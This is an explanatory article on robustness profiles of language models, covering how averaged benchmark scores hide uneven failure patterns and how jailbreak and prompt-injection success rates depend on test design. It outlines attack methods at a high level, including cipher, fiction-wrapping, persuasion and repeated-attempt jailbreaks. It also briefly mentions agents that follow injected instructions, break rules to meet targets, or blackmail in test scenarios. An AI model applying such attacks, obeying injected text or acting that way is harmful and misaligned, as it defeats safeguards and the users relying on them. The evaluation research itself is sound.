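# Robustness profiles of language models: what a single benchmark score hides, and whether the pattern lasts

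## What a robustness profile is

A robustness profile records how often a language model fails under each of many conditions, such as when a user misspells a question, a tool returns an error, or somebody tries to trick the model into helping with a crime. Robustness is how well the model keeps its correct or safe behaviour when the input or the surroundings change. Published results usually merge such conditions into one average, but two models with equal averages may have quite different weak points, which their profiles would show.

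### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the appeal of one number

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset contains items such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests that a model should refuse. A judge, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each response succeeds. The metric turns these verdicts into a score, most simply by dividing the number of successes by the number of items, so a model with 870 right answers out of 1,000 scores 87%. That figure is an aggregate score, a single number that summarises results over many items or conditions. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the metric is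 usually a single number, and the field generally treats the models with the best scores as the state of the art.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores. Leaderboards are popular among researchers because they give a quick overview of the top models, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) explains. Some leaderboards use votes instead of an answer key. On the best-known of these, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor submits a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, or marks them as tied or both bad. A formula like the one used in chess then converts the wins and losses into one rating per model. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these judgments on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking leans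 towards what programmers want.

Buyers wanted numbers like these long before language models existed. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to computer purchasing. In 1962 a commercial series of reports began measuring how different machines performed on prototype tasks, so customers no longer had to compare vendors' features one by one. By 1976 the US government was using standard test programs when it bought computers. Buyers of language models face much the same problem. *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026) describes how a firm that needs a model to summarise sales reports can choose among hundreds, and how companies often use ranking platforms to shorten the list. NIST, the US standards agency, has an agreement with the government's purchasing arm to support AI evaluation during procurement.

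Developers have their own reasons to use a single score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls an average success rate a "clean optimization target", since developers can judge a change to the model by whether it raises the number. Raji and colleagues recount that when speech and translation researchers adopted shared tasks with automatic scoring in the 1980s, they could check their experiments every hour instead of waiting for results twice a year. Companies also use high rankings in their marketing, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* points out.

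A single benchmark score is less precise than its decimal places suggest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that several models shared the top tier in 12 of them. MIT News reports that removing two of the more than 57,000 votes on one voting platform changed which model ranked first. Some votes carry almost no information. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 requests that consisted only of a greeting, and voters still named a winner in 79% of those cases. NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on all the similar items it might have contained, and a buyer cares about the latter.

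### Accidental change and deliberate attack

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness broadly as the ability to maintain consistent performance and intended behaviour despite variations in inputs, contexts or data. These variations include typing errors, unfamiliar subject matter and deliberate manipulation. The most useful distinction for reading a profile is between changes not meant to cause harm and changes designed to cause a failure.

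Accidental change can be very slight. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) reworded instructions, reordered multiple-choice answers and repeated runs with different random seeds, but included no attacks. They tested open models released up to 2024. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 70.5% and 69.5% under one arrangement of the answers, and 75% and 63% under another. The models look about equal under the first arrangement, but the larger one looks clearly better under the second. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude attacks from their twelve metrics of agent reliability, which cover only natural variation and incidental faults.

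A failure rate means something different under attack, because an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. When inputs change by accident, the rate estimates how often ordinary users will run into trouble, provided the test conditions resemble ordinary use. Under attack, the rate also depends on the attacker's skill and patience. If an attack works once in a hundred tries on average, someone who makes a hundred independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that a judge counts as having made the model misbehave. Counting by attempt and counting by request can give very different figures for the same model.

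Two kinds of attack recur throughout the literature. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safety training forbids, such as giving dangerous instructions, and the attacker is normally the user. A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions placed in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The user is often the victim, as when someone asks an assistant to summarise a message that contains instructions to do something else. A model might resist one kind of attack well and the other badly, since jailbreaks test whether it refuses a request and prompt injections test whether it can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

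Official terminology has not always distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (January 2024), the software developer Simon Willison objected that NIST's catalogue of attacks classified jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition lists direct and indirect prompt injection and a further category for misuse. Anyone comparing "prompt injection" rates across studies therefore has to check which attacks each study counted.

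The EU's AI Act makes the broader distinction between accidents and attacks. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, one paragraph covers the resilience of high-risk systems to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and another covers their resilience to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities. The article will also require makers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it does not require a failure rate for each condition.

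### Models as rows, conditions as columns

Researchers argued for reporting many measures before today's chatbots existed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester records failure rates in a grid, with a row for each linguistic ability, such as negation or the handling of names, and a column for each type of test. The systems they tested included two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that label a sentence as positive or negative. BERT scored 92.7% on a standard benchmark and RoBERTa 94.8%, but on sentences in which a negation at the end reverses a negative expectation, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

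*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), did something similar on a larger scale. It tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios and measured up to seven properties in each, including accuracy, calibration, robustness and toxicity. In one often-cited result, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers introduced small changes such as typos. That fall was an exception. Across all scenarios, accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, so the more accurate model was usually also the more robust one.

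Both projects point towards the same kind of table, with one row for each model, one column for each condition or test item, and a failure rate in every cell. Each row is a profile. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides a small example. Golsefid took 100 grade-school mathematics problems and generated 4,473 variants, most of which changed the text but not the right answer. The score for each model and type of change is the share of correct answers, with more weight on variants that changed more of the text. The failure rates below are 100% minus that score. The last column is the plain average of the six before it.

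| Model | Rewording | Noisy spelling | Formatting | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 8.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 26.0 | 9.7 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 13.3 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 30.8 | 24.1 |
| phi4-mini | 31.5 | 52.8 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 22.4 | 43.9 | 34.1 |

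The numbers are included to show how such a table works. All four models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. The table also omits a seventh family of tests, in which the problem has no answer and a judge grades the response on a scale.

Every row splits into a level and a shape. The level of a profile is its average, and the shape is the pattern that remains after subtracting that average from each entry. If *y*(*i*, *j*) is the failure rate of model *i* under condition *j*, and *L*(*i*) is the mean of row *i*, then the shape is the list of differences *y*(*i*, *j*) − *L*(*i*), which always add up to zero. For gpt-4o-mini, which has trouble with surplus text, the differences are −10.8, −9.4, −5.3, +7.6, +11.1 and +6.7. For phi4-mini, which has trouble with misspelt text, they are −2.6, +18.7, −7.3, −7.0, −11.7 and +9.8.

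An aggregate score shows a profile's level but not its shape. gpt-4o-mini beats phi4-mini by ten points on level, but it fails more often on problems with irrelevant sentences and much more often on problems with padding. A ranking inversion occurs when the order of two models flips like this under a different test condition. A company with long, wordy documents would choose the wrong model if it went by the average.

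A high failure rate under some condition does not necessarily mean that the condition made the model worse. Phi4-mini already failed 27.7% of the time on the original, unaltered problems, so padding did not hurt it, while gpt-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 10.7% to 35.2%. Golsefid therefore also reports a "collapse point", the mildest severity at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own starting accuracy. This measure is similar to shape, except that it compares a condition with the model's undisturbed performance rather than with its performance under other conditions.

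### Measuring agreement between profiles

Researchers check whether two profiles have the same shape by computing a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Three versions are common.

Pearson correlation uses the failure rates themselves. A value near 1 means that the rates in one row increase almost linearly with those in the other.

Spearman correlation replaces each failure rate with its rank within the row, then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. A value near 1 means that ranking the conditions by failure rate gives nearly the same order for both models.

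Kendall correlation is the share of all pairs of conditions that the two models order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. With no ties, a value of 0.2 means the models agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%.

The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all ignore level, meaning how often a model fails overall. The Pearson correlation between o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash is 0.97, though gemini-2.5-flash fails about two and a half times as often. For the same two rows, the Spearman correlation is 0.43 and the Kendall correlation 0.20. Pearson is so much higher because both models have far higher values for conflicting instructions than for the other conditions. Without that column, it drops to 0.25. The rank-based measures are also fragile, since several of the ranks depend on differences of a tenth of a point, which could easily reverse if the test were repeated. For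 gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini, all three measures are negative (−0.40, −0.60 and −0.47), so the conclusion that their profiles have different shapes does not depend on which one is used. Even so, all of these correlations are based on only six conditions, which is very few.

Rows can also correlate highly because some conditions are hard for every model. Each of the four models had one of its three highest failure rates under conflicting instructions. Researchers therefore often subtract each column's average as well as each row's to isolate what is peculiar to one model.

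The same formulas apply to columns. Two columns correlate when the models that do badly under one condition also do badly under the other. Jung and colleagues used Spearman correlation this way to order categories of request by how closely each category's ranking of models matches the overall ranking. When many columns correlate, statisticians may infer a latent factor, an unobserved variable that influences scores on several tests.

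The table leaves three questions open. The first is whether profiles differ much in shape. If models differ mostly in their overall level of robustness, a single average loses little. The second is whether models fall into groups with similar shapes. If they do, a buyer who knows a model's group can guess at weaknesses that nobody has tested yet. The third is whether the pattern lasts. Each profile comes from one set of attacks, one version of the model and one deployment setting, which includes the system prompt, the tools, the language and everything else around the model in use. How far a developer can plan around the pattern depends on whether it stays the same when any of these changes.

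## What averaging leaves out

An average attack success rate (ASR) depends on how often each type of attack works and on how much weight each type gets. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time against one type of attack and 50% against another, while model B fails 30% and 35% of the time. Which model looks safer on average depends on the weights.

### Choosing the weights

| Failure rate (%) | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
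|---|---|---|---|
| First attack type | 10 | 30 | A |
| Second attack type | 50 | 35 | B |
| Mean with equal weights | 30 | 32.5 | A |
| Mean weighted 20/80 for a particular deployment | 42 | 34 | B |
| Worst case | 50 | 35 | B |

A does better on the equal-weight mean, but a company that expects 80% of attacks to be of the second type should choose B. The models tie when about 43% of attacks are of the first type.

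Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the designer divides up the test. If the designer adds a third attack type that is nearly a copy of the second, the averages become 36.7% for A and 33.3% for B, and the order reverses although neither model has changed. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which proposes weights that resist such duplication, points out that tasks in a benchmark, unlike voters in an election, need not be treated equally. Developers often use equal weights anyway. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an overall score that weights every category equally, which the developers used to compare versions of their model and as a target to improve.

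A deployment-weighted mean works well for accidental failures, because a company can count the users who make typing errors or paste in long documents. Attackers are harder to count, and they drop methods that fail, so the worst case is often the better guide to security. *INSEP* (2026) compares defences against tampering with open models. Scoring them on the most harmful attack instead of the average one cut one defence's composite score by 7% and another's by 58%.

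Even the worst case can understate the danger if an attacker can try both methods on every request. Model A would then fail on 50% to 60% of requests and model B on 35% to 65%, depending on how often both methods succeed on the same request. Only results for individual requests can show which model is safer against such an attacker.

Failure rates also leave out how much harm each failure does. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, models gave unsafe answers least often in the illegal activities category (18.3%), but that category had the highest rate of answers that a wrongdoer could readily act on (13.3%). Some benchmarks weight failures by severity. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) counts a critical security flaw four times as heavily as a medium one, and also gives an unweighted score. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency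 Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found severity weights in only two of 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

If one model has a lower failure rate than another in every column, it ranks higher under any weighting. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports results close to this case. Franco attacked three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated methods. One searches for a successful wording by trial and error, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion.

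| ASR (%) | Search | Persuasion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5.02 | 0.42 | 2.72 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52 | 3.00 | 5.76 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75 | 7.63 | 8.19 |

The order is the same in every column, so no weighting of the two methods can change it. But the average hides that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are almost level against search and far apart against persuasion. The order changes when Franco groups the results by subject. Fable 5 is the worst of the three on misinformation, and Opus 4.8 is most vulnerable to technical requests such as exploit development. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two, which may account for some of its higher rates.

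Changing the weights can also have fairly little effect on rankings of many models. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long documents, combines three categories by a harmonic mean, which pulls the overall score towards the lowest of the three. One category contains two tests, and using just one of them moved no model by more than four places. But when the researchers dropped the whole category, a model with a very low score in it rose from 24th to 18th. Weights most affect models with uneven profiles, and an average also describes these models worst.

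Some researchers treat each task in a benchmark as a ballot that ranks the models. According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, and found a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its overall ranking. Adding varied conditions to a test makes it more informative, but also makes its ranking less stable.

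### HARMONY

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model's performance spreads over a benchmark. A model that knows little about plants could still get a high average score on a biology test that consists mostly of questions on animals.

The first step is to divide the benchmark into subdomains. For each pair of questions, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words in the answer, and a clustering program then groups questions on which these probabilities are similar. Let *w*(*i*) be the share of questions in subdomain *i*, *s*(*i*) the model's accuracy there, *m* its accuracy overall and *k* the number of subdomains. Each subdomain gets a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the overall figure and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

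*K*(*i*) = exp(−((*s*(*i*) − *m*) / *b*)²)

The bandwidth *b* controls how fast the score falls. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points. The next step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*(*i*) = *w*(*i*) × *K*(*i*) / Σ *w*(*j*) × *K*(*j*)

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

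*H* = −(1 / log *k*) × Σ *p*(*i*) × log *p*(*i*)

*H* is 1 when all the shares are equal, and it approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly all of the total. For a model that scores 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% on four subdomains of equal size, *H* is 0.79, because the weak subdomain's share is almost zero.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). HARMONY varied widely across benchmarks, and it tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low (a correlation of −0.79). As model size increased, HARMONY rose (performance became more even) within the Gemma and OLMo families but fell within Qwen and Llama.

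The researchers tested whether low HARMONY matters in practice by removing questions that closely resembled others and scoring the models again. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. They had removed more questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which could have explained the difference, but the pattern held when they removed the same proportion from each.

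On college-level tests, average HARMONY for the Qwen3 models was 0.85 in biology, where the overall order of the models held in every subdomain with one exception, and 0.75 in physics. In physics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 4-billion one by 69.6% to 58.8% overall but lost to it in special relativity and electromagnetism. These reversals are weak evidence by themselves, since the subdomain scores correspond to margins of two questions out of 14 and one out of six.

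HARMONY can rate uneven performance as even and even performance as uneven. A model that scores 90%, 90%, 50% and 50% on four equal subdomains gets a perfect 1 because all four scores are equally far from the average of 70%. Two subdomains of equal size always give 1, so models A and B in the example above would both look perfectly even. But if a model is equally accurate on two subdomains that contain 90% and 10% of the questions, *H* is only 0.47, even though the average describes the model exactly. A low value is a reason to look at the separate scores, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend, but a high value is not a reason to skip them.

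### Twenty models and ten safety policies

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten rules for a chatbot, such as not impersonating real people, and used an automated platform, Aymara AI, to generate questions meant to make a model break them. Twenty commercial models answered the questions between May and June 2025. The platform also graded the answers, and its grades matched a human rater's on 93% of a sample. Contreras discarded questions that the platform had graded inconsistently, which left 226, or about 23 per rule.

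The models gave safe answers 73.2% of the time on average, but few individual results were close to that figure. The average was 95.7% for misinformation, 53.8% for professional advice and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5, the safest model overall, averaged 86.2% but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Command R came last with an average of 52.4% but scored 90.9% on misinformation. Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what counts as a violation. Contreras counts imitating a public figure as one, but suggests that developers may regard it as satire.

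No pair of models differed significantly once Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons, even though the best and worst were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to the small sample, since each model contributed only ten scores, one per rule. An overall test did find some difference among the 20 models (F = 1.68, p = 0.04).

The choice of statistical test probably matters as much as the sample size. The test compared the models' averages without allowing for some rules being hard for every model, so it counted the large differences between rules as noise. The published figures imply that about 64% of the variation among the 200 scores lies between rules and 15% between models' averages. The remaining 21% combines chance with individual models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Subtracting each rule's average first would raise F from 1.68 to about 6.4, far beyond what chance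 would normally produce. The lack of significant pairs is therefore poor evidence that the models are equally safe.

### Using one safety benchmark in place of another

A company that reports a single benchmark result as its agent's safety in effect gives every other test a weight of zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether this is reasonable. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent resists prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for its user. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the comparisons use the other three benchmarks.

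R-Judge's main metric, F1, can rank a program that always answers "unsafe" above models that can, to some extent, tell safe records from unsafe ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so the program would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five have some ability to tell the records apart.

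F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, as statisticians already knew. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for a program that always answers "unsafe".

Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with the other benchmarks using its specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels as harmless. The table shows five of the 18 models that had results on all three benchmarks, with their rank among the 18 in brackets. Higher scores indicate safer models.

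| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| Nova-Lite | 0.94 (2nd) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.76 (5th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but last or nearly last on the other benchmarks. Incompetence may partly explain its AgentHarm result, because the benchmark counts failed attempts at harmful tasks as safe.

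These benchmarks need not agree, because spotting danger in a record, ignoring a stranger's instructions and refusing a harmful job are different skills, and a model could easily have one without the others. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that disagreement does not make any of the benchmarks invalid. They object to substituting one score for another, because a developer who did so could choose a different model. The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions, as the rankings hardly changed when the researchers resampled the questions. The benchmarks also partly agree, since o3-mini and Nova-Lite are in the top six on all three.

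An apparent disagreement between two benchmarks can result from testing too few models. Wang and colleagues first found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety across seven models. This suggested a trade-off in which models that refused more harmful tasks also flagged more harmless records as dangerous. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

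Newer models also rank differently across benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested 12, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules to meet a target. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would average 0.25. One reason is that ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so it could not separate them.

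GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Both benchmarks test resistance to prompt injection, so a difference in what they target does not explain the gap. Li and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo result as a real weakness in capable agents that follow every instruction they encounter. If they are right, InjecAgent did not detect that weakness in any of the three models.

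Two tests in the audit did agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that used three published jailbreaks to make forbidden requests. To remove the influence of general knowledge, they ranked the models on each test, subtracted the ranks predicted from their scores on two knowledge exams (MMLU and GPQA), and correlated the remainders. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, compared with −0.11 for R-Judge specificity and +0.21 for InjecAgent.

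AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their +0.72 correlation suggests that they measure this consistently, but it is little evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only +0.13. The +0.72 estimate is also imprecise. Resampling the companies that made the models gave a range from +0.17 to +0.97, which would include zero if two models with missing AgentHarm results had scored very well.

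Wang and colleagues also looked for a latent factor behind the three safety scores and the two knowledge scores. In the models' ranks, they found no factor that passed a standard check, which requires it to explain more variation than a factor from random data of the same size. The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was only 0.22. AgentHarm scores tended to fall as the other four rose, but this pattern disappeared when Meta's models were left out. Wang and colleagues therefore do not infer a common safety factor, though 18 models are too few to rule one out.

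## How measurement can create or hide a profile

When two models have different entries in the same column of a profile table, the difference may come from the models or from how they were tested. Each entry depends on the requests the testers chose, the attack's settings, the number of attempts, the randomness of the model's output and the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for all similar patients. Two ASRs are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same kind of probability. Chouldechova and colleagues found errors in well-cited jailbreak papers that closely resemble comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

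### The requests

Suppose a model would fail on 30% of all requests of some kind, and a tester tries 50 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, about 9 points, if each model gets its own random sample. The measured failure rates of two equally vulnerable models would therefore differ by more than 18 points about one time in 20. Using the same requests for both models usually reduces this error, because an unusually difficult sample raises both rates.

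The more scores a profile compares, the more likely a large gap is to appear by chance. If two identical models each face 50 requests under each of ten attack types, the largest of the ten gaps between their scores will exceed 17 percentage points about half the time. Someone looking for a weakness particular to one model would notice that gap first. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in one review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Testing too few models can also produce misleading patterns. For example, a correlation that Wang and colleagues found across seven models disappeared when they tested 18.

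A large test can still include very few prompts in some categories. In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) sent 2,000 attack prompts to each of five models between July and November 2025. Their results by technique follow.

| ASR (%) | Privilege escalation | Logic subversion | Obfuscation | Role impersonation | Social engineering |
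|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |

Onitiju and Vakilinia do not give the number of prompts for each technique, but the percentages allow a good guess. Every entry for privilege escalation and logic subversion is a multiple of 25%, which suggests four prompts each. The entries for social engineering fit six prompts, and those for role impersonation fit 29. Most of the remaining prompts probably used obfuscation, since each model's obfuscation rate is within 2.5 percentage points of its overall rate.

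If so, the 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo means four successful attacks out of four, and the 0% for Llama 2 means none out of four. The 95% confidence intervals are 40% to 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% to 60% for Llama 2. Two equally vulnerable models would seldom differ this sharply, but the table contains 50 pairs of entries, so one such difference could arise by chance. Onitiju and Vakilinia nevertheless describe Llama 2's resistance as complete and advise against using GPT-3.5 Turbo where privileges matter. Gemini's result on role impersonation has better support, with apparently 11 successful attacks out of 29, against two out of 29 for three other models.

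Adding requests to a benchmark does not help if they aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which asked about ordinary activities such as using dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. An earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In such a category, a model that answers innocent questions looks less safe than one that refuses them.

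### Attack settings and repeated attempts

Most attacks have settings, such as how many worked examples to show the model. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) studied an attack that teaches a model a cipher and then makes the harmful request in that cipher. They tried 36 settings on 100 requests.

| ASR (%) | Best setting | Mean of all settings | At least one setting works |
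|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 43 |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, so the settings don't distort the ranking if every model is tested on all of them. But in 15 of the 36 settings, the attack never worked on Mistral-7B. A tester who used one of those settings on Mistral-7B and the best setting on Llama-3.1-8B would report attack success rates of 0% and 17%, and rank the two models in the wrong order.

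Repeated attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For example, a steady model might fail 2% of the time on every request, while a patchy model always fails on the same tenth of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, their ASRs are 2% and 10%. With more attempts, the share of requests on which the steady model has failed at least once passes 10% at the sixth attempt and reaches 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, after 50. The patchy model's share stays at 10%. Testers who instead measure the share of attempts that succeed will get 2% and 10% however many attempts they make, and will miss the reversal.

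Recent models show a similar gap between success per attempt and success per scenario. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, an automated attacker's individual attempts rarely succeeded in areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, but at least one attempt worked in most scenarios.

Some published comparisons mix the two counts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of the 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, and 83% worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

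Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 requests. One attack wraps the request in layers of fiction, and another keeps rewriting it. On Vicuna, the fiction attack scored 32% with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers allowed five responses for the fiction attack and only one search for rewriting, the ranking reversed, with scores of 66% and 16%. Cutting the number of searches also changed how rewriting explored, so its lower score may not be due to fewer responses alone. Even so, a study that used the fiction attack with one response per request on one model and five on another could find a 34-point gap even if both models were Vicuna.

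### Temperature and continuous measures of risk

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues varied it for two Llama 2 models. As temperature increased, the average ASR from one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when there are many attempts. Models often have different default temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at 0.8 but Qwen3 at 0.6, so some of the difference between Qwen3 and the other two could come from temperature.

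Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, replace the yes-or-no result for each request with a set of probabilities. They found the 100 most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer and made the model complete an answer from each one 100 times. The share of harmful completions is the risk of that opening. Weighting these risks by how likely the model is to produce each opening gives the model's exposure in ordinary use, whereas a plain average counts rare openings as much as common ones.

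Researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B on 100 harmful requests. Some requests seemed safe because the most likely opening of the model's answer never led to a harmful answer in 100 tries. For 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen3.8, at least one other opening led to harmful answers at least half the time. The models would rarely produce most of these openings unprompted. Gemma 4's exposure to unaltered requests was only 3.5%, compared with an unweighted average of 14.2%. The hidden risk matters mainly when an attacker can make many attempts or control how the answer begins.

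Zhou and Wang also simulated a defence that steers the model away from risky openings. When they picked the strongest attack for each request without regard to the defence, the defence cut Gemma 3's exposure from 97% to 57%. When they picked attacks with the defence in mind, exposure fell only from 91% to 87%. A company that relies on a profile of the undefended model could thus misjudge which attack is its product's main weakness.

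The method requires up to 10,000 answers per request, and the results depend on one judge, Qwen3.8 27B, which also graded its own answers. If Qwen graded its own answers more leniently than Gemma's, its lower figures overstate its safety.

### The judge

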